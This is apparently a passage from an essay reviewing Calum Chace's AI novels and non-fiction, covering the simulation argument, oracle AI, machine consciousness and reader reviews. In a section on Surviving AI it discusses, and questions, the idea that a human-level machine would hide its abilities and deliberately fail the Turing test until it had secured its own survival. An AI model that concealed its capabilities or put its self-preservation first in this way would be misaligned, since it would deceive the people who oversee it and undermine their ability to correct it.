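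The best reply is that the Boltzmann conclusion undermines its own evidence. A chance brain's memories of physics would be accidents, so it would have no reason to trust the theory that predicts such brains. Someone might object to the simulation argument in the same way, and *The Simulation Argument FAQ* includes the question of whether being in a simulation would undermine the reasoning. The objection is much weaker there, because either we aren't simulated, so our evidence about computers is sound and the argument goes through, or we already live in a simulation, in line with the third claim. The reply to the Boltzmann conclusion does weaken the simple head count, because it excludes some observers who would feel just like us.

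### Simulators who can end the run

The formula counts simulated people but does not include what the simulators want. If Maneri's account of the novel's ending is right, the simulators would rather move Matt into the past than shut his world down.

Bostrom had already raised the possibility that simulators might end a run, and the 2003 paper contains a plausible motive, which is that a very advanced simulated civilization might require too much computing to continue. If Matt ran at a million times human speed, he would need about as much computing as a million ordinary people, so about 7,000 copies of him would need as much as everyone alive when the novel came out. No reader mentions computing demands as the simulators' reason, but they would explain why the trouble starts with Matt and why moving him into the past would solve it.

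The ending also seems inconsistent with what Chace said in his interview, because these simulators can stop AI whenever they like. In a passage Chace quotes in his review, Bostrom writes that the sensible thing for children with a bomb would be to fetch an adult, but that there is no "grown-up in sight". The simulators in Chace's novel are such grown-ups, though they may be willing to delete the simulated world.

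A New York Times article suggested that scientists shouldn't test whether we live in a simulation, in case the simulators shut it down when we find out. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) replies that they could react to the discovery only if they were monitoring us. Simulators who watch that closely could probably also change the result of an experiment or remove the person who ran it, which would be far less wasteful than destroying a universe. In Maneri's version of the ending, the simulators move one young man and let everyone else carry on.

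## The sequel, the non-fiction and the readers

According to Maneri, the first novel ends with the simulators sending Matt into the past. The sequel, *Pandora's Oracle*, begins after American spies have taken him prisoner.

### Pandora's Oracle

Chace wrote a first draft of the sequel the year after *Pandora's Brain*, disliked it and left it on his computer. He moved on to books about AI and decided that he probably wasn't a novelist. About a year before he finished the sequel, he met a writing coach, who taught him how to structure a novel and went through the book with him line by line while he rewrote all of it. Chace thought the result "pretty damn good" and offered free copies to anyone who would review it. The sequel came out on 21 February 2021 under Three Cs, the same imprint as the first novel. The bookseller Readings lists it at 326 pages, about a fifth shorter than *Pandora's Brain*.

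Chace sets out the sequel's premise on his website. A group within the US intelligence services captures Matt's uploaded mind and effectively freezes it before he can achieve "a fraction of his potential". A couple of years later, the group needs his help against an existential threat to humanity. Matt agrees, despite terrifying risks, because he has plans of his own. Chace doesn't say what the threat or the plans are.

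This is hard to reconcile with the ending Maneri describes, because a Matt living in the past wouldn't be on a government computer. Anyone with the files can copy an upload, so perhaps both things happen to different copies, or perhaps Chace dropped the twist when he rewrote the book. He says newcomers can start with the sequel, which would be awkward if its plot depended heavily on the simulators.

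The premise also makes it less clear that Matt ever became superintelligent. Chace says the sequel describes the world after the first artificial superintelligence arrives, but in the same few lines he says the spies stop Matt when he has barely begun. Both statements could be true if Matt's potential is high enough. If he could eventually think a million times faster than a person, for example, one per cent of that would still be 10,000 times human speed. The more natural reading is that he had hardly started and was the first superintelligence only in the sense that he was on his way to becoming one.

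Stopping Matt early is convenient for a novelist, because a Matt who has only just thawed can still have thoughts that Chace is able to write down. In November 2015 Chace told Sophie Roell, in *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for the website Five Books, that he would love to write about the life of a superintelligent creature but isn't superintelligent himself. He compared the task to an ant writing about the inner life of a human. He dates the abandoned draft of the sequel to the same year.

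The one novel Chace recommended to Roell was Egan's *Permutation City*, in which the rich run their uploads in real time and poorer people can afford only slow machines. Matt's captors have gone further and stopped him completely or almost completely. If they paused the program completely, he would not notice the two years that passed between one thought and the next.

The title probably refers to Bostrom as well as to the Greeks. In *Superintelligence*, an oracle is a machine that only answers questions, which is one way to use a superintelligence without letting it act. But somebody has to act on the answers. Some are easy to check once found, such as the password to a safe, but a plan for saving humanity is much harder to check, especially when the adviser is a prisoner with plans of his own.

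### Surviving AI

The non-fiction that kept Chace away from the sequel began with *Surviving AI* in September 2015, about six months after he launched the novel. *Surviving AI* covers technological unemployment and then the possible creation of a superintelligence (Chace, 2015). Chace uses the term "economic singularity" for the point at which machines can do almost any job better and more cheaply than people, and he devoted a separate book to it in 2016. Both books have reached their third editions, according to London Futurists, the podcast Chace hosts with the futurist David Wood.

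One Goodreads reader described *Surviving AI* as a companion to the novel. AdonisGuilfoyle, writing on LibraryThing in October 2015, thought it made the novel unnecessary because it covered the same topics "in the exact same words" and with "less eye-rolling dialogue". If the wording does match, Chace probably reused text from the novel in *Surviving AI*, since the novel was on sale first. He was also running a blog about AI and may have drawn on it for both books. No other reviewer on the two sites says the wording matches, and only a comparison of the full texts could settle whether it does.

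In a passage from *Surviving AI* that Goodreads users have picked out, Chace argues that people might not notice the first machine with human-level intelligence, because it might quickly understand its situation and hide until it had secured its own survival. He writes that any machine smart enough to pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to convince human judges in conversation that it is human, "would be smart enough not to".

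A machine that can hold a good conversation may not be able to hide, or have any reason to. To hide, it would have to realise that people are watching, expect them to interfere and have some goal that their interference would spoil. It would also have to succeed at its first attempt, when it is at its weakest and its makers may be reading its records. Matt could hardly hide his awakening, because the people who scanned him would be waiting for it, but he could still hide how clever he was becoming.

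### How Chace's views changed

In the interview with Roell, Chace put human-level AI four to eight decades away, or between about 2055 and 2095. He thought Kurzweil's date of 2029 was too optimistic. Ten years later, in the Forbes article *The Road to Superintelligence*, Chace (2025) gave 2030 as one common estimate for superintelligence. He added that estimates ranged widely, and he didn't offer a date of his own.

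The estimates concern nearly the same thing under different names. In the Forbes article, Chace defines superintelligence as an AI that can do any cognitive task an adult human can, which is close to what he called artificial general intelligence in 2015. He now thinks the older term has so many definitions that people should probably stop using it. His definition of superintelligence requires much less than a mind far beyond the best human ones, and a faithful upload of Matt would meet it more or less as soon as it woke.

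Most of the article is a list of 21 things that people have and machines lack, including consciousness, volition, taste, hunches, common sense and the ability to take on lasting obligations. An upload would inherit nearly all of them from the scanned person. Engineers who start from scratch have to produce each one unless it proves unnecessary, as some probably will. Chace notes that philosophers disagree about whether superintelligence requires consciousness, and a program with no taste might still outthink every physicist. His entries on long-range planning and original research have quickly become less accurate since November 2025.

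Chace has long expected superintelligence to be either very good or very bad for humanity, with little in between, but he has also changed his mind about who will decide which it is. In 2015 he told Roell that the deciding factor was "largely us", because there was still time to make the machines safe. In *Machine consciousness*, an undated essay written after he co-founded the company Conscium, he says it is very unlikely that people will decide. He expects the machines to decide, and thinks people may be able to do no more than nudge them.

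The newer view fits better with the doubt about permanent goals that Chace raised in his review of Bostrom. He repeated that doubt to Roell in 2015, so he was already a little unsure of human control.

In June 2023, Chace and Wood debated four possible outcomes of superintelligence on their podcast: cease, control, catastrophe and consent (*The 4 Cs of Superintelligence*, 2023). They included "cease" although Chace had said in 2015 that AI can't be stopped. "Consent" is presumably the case he describes in the essay, where the machines like people and decide to help them.

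### Whether a conscious machine would be safer

Chace wants the nudge to be towards consciousness, which he defines as "the experience of experiencing". He starts from the idea that people have moral value because they are conscious. He thinks a superintelligence with no experiences could grasp this only in the abstract, while a conscious one would know from its own case what people meant. He concludes that a conscious superintelligence would be safer for humans.

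The argument is weakest where it moves from knowing what suffering is like to caring about it, since torturers know what pain is like and inflict it anyway. Chace uses chimpanzees to show how completely a more intelligent species can control another's fate, and human consciousness hasn't helped them much. The argument is more convincing for an upload like Matt, who remembers being hurt and already loves particular people. A machine whose experiences had nothing in common with human ones might understand suffering no better than an unconscious program.

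Conscious machines could also become victims. Chace borrows Bostrom's term "mind crime" for imprisoning, hurting or killing minds that have no bodies. The spies in *Pandora's Oracle* commit mind crime by this definition. Chace warns that people may soon build billions of AI agents, and that mistreating them could become the worst atrocity humans ever committed. He wants researchers to learn both how to make machines conscious and how to avoid it, which is sensible because he sees danger in both outcomes.

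Until scientists agree on the signs of consciousness, Chace proposes a tougher version of the Turing test. If a machine convinces a panel of sophisticated judges over several days that it is conscious, he thinks people will have to accept that it is. But a program that has learned from millions of human descriptions of feelings might talk about them just as well without having any. The test is also hard to reconcile with the suggestion in *Surviving AI* that a clever enough machine would fail on purpose. If so, the judges would miss the machines that matter most.

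Consciousness is now a large part of Chace's work. Conscium describes itself as "the world's first applied AI consciousness research organisation", according to *Introducing Conscium, with Daniel Hulme and Ted Lappas*, from Chace and Wood's podcast. The company provided the initial funding for PRISM, the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines, a non-profit whose podcast Chace co-hosts. In July 2025 he discussed empathy in conscious AI as a safety strategy on the Future of Life Institute's *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*.

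His latest book on the subject is *Perspectives on Machine Consciousness* (Chace and Lappas, 2026), a collection he edited with Lappas, Conscium's technology chief. The bookseller Adlibris lists it at 384 pages, with a publication date of 22 September 2026. Several chapters cover subjects from the novels, including one on consciousness in science fiction, one on mind uploading and one called "Should the First Superintelligence be Conscious?" The book ends with Conscium's manifesto. Chace is the company's marketing chief, so he has a commercial reason to want people to take machine consciousness seriously, though he was writing about it long before his involvement with the company.

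### Ratings and reviews

Readers have been kinder to Chace's non-fiction than to his first novel. These are the Goodreads figures from early 2026:

| Book | Ratings | Average out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| *Pandora's Brain* | 239 | 3.59 |
| *Pandora's Oracle* | 14 | 3.86 |
| *Surviving AI* | 608 | 3.88 |
| *The Economic Singularity* | 598 | 3.85 |

*Pandora's Brain* and *Surviving AI* each have hundreds of ratings, and the gap between their scores is too wide to be an accident. The sequel's higher score means very little, because if one of the four people who gave it five stars had given it one, its average would have dropped to 3.57, just below the first novel's. People who disliked the first book were also less likely to read the second. Nobody had written a review of the sequel on Goodreads, so the only comparison of the two novels comes from the sequel's publicity, where the games executive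 Jeff Pinsker says *Pandora's Oracle* is "even better".

LibraryThing has only seven ratings for *Pandora's Brain*, averaging 3.71. On Goodreads, 56% of ratings were four or five stars and 4% were one star.

The warmest praise comes from people who knew Chace. Hertling met him at a roundtable on the risks of AI, read an early draft in a day or two and called it a "tour de force" of ideas about the singularity. He lists a simulated universe among those ideas, which supports Maneri's account of the ending. Wood, who now hosts the podcast with Chace, found the novel "captivating" and expected it to make many readers aware of what AI could do. Danaylov ranked it among the most philosophical science fiction novels he had read recently, and noted that Chace was a valuable contributor to his website.

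The praise may be sincere, but Chace chose the six endorsements on his own site, including Hertling's and Wood's, and authors don't print unfavourable ones. In a single sentence, the crime novelist Peter James said he loved the concepts, but he didn't mention the characters.

Many other readers criticised the characters. Lori complained that each had one problem and one personality trait, which Chace repeated throughout the book. She wondered whether this was deliberate, since people in a simulation could well lack depth. The reader from June 2020 blamed the writing, finding the characters much alike and the dialogue mechanical. An early reviewer who enjoyed the book thought Matt was too perfect.

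Some readers also objected to the kidnapping. AdonisGuilfoyle could not believe that rival researchers would abduct a college student, and wrote that credibility had "stretched to the limit and then snapped". A reader called Frederik, who was fascinated by the subject, nearly gave up a third of the way through because of the thriller plot. Another thought the book read as if Chace had written it in reverse, with the early events there only to make the later ones possible. These complaints concern structure, which Chace says his coach taught him before he rewrote the sequel.

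Readers disagreed more about the science. Jim found the discussion of consciousness shallow, and in 2021 Marcus van der Erve called the technological premise "simplistic" and "naive". Alex Mu already knew much of the material but still paused the recording to note things to look up. Several reviewers recommended the novel as an introduction, which may explain some of the disagreement, since explanations that help newcomers can seem like lectures to readers who already know the subject. A reader who signs as D. gave the ideas five stars and the novel one, for an overall rating of three.

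At least eight of the thirty people who wrote reviews on Goodreads said they had received a free copy, usually of the audiobook. Some Audible listeners also had free copies. This may have made the early reviews a little friendlier, but not everyone with a free copy gave the book unqualified praise. Jim, for example, had one. Eight people can't have moved the average of 239 ratings very far.

A brief web search found no reviews of either novel in the press, scholarship or writing on AI safety, though it could easily have missed one. Newspapers and journals seldom review self-published fiction, so the lack of reviews is weak evidence about the books' quality. Without such reviews, the most detailed criticism of the science in *Pandora's Brain* comes from Jim, who listened to only about half of the book.
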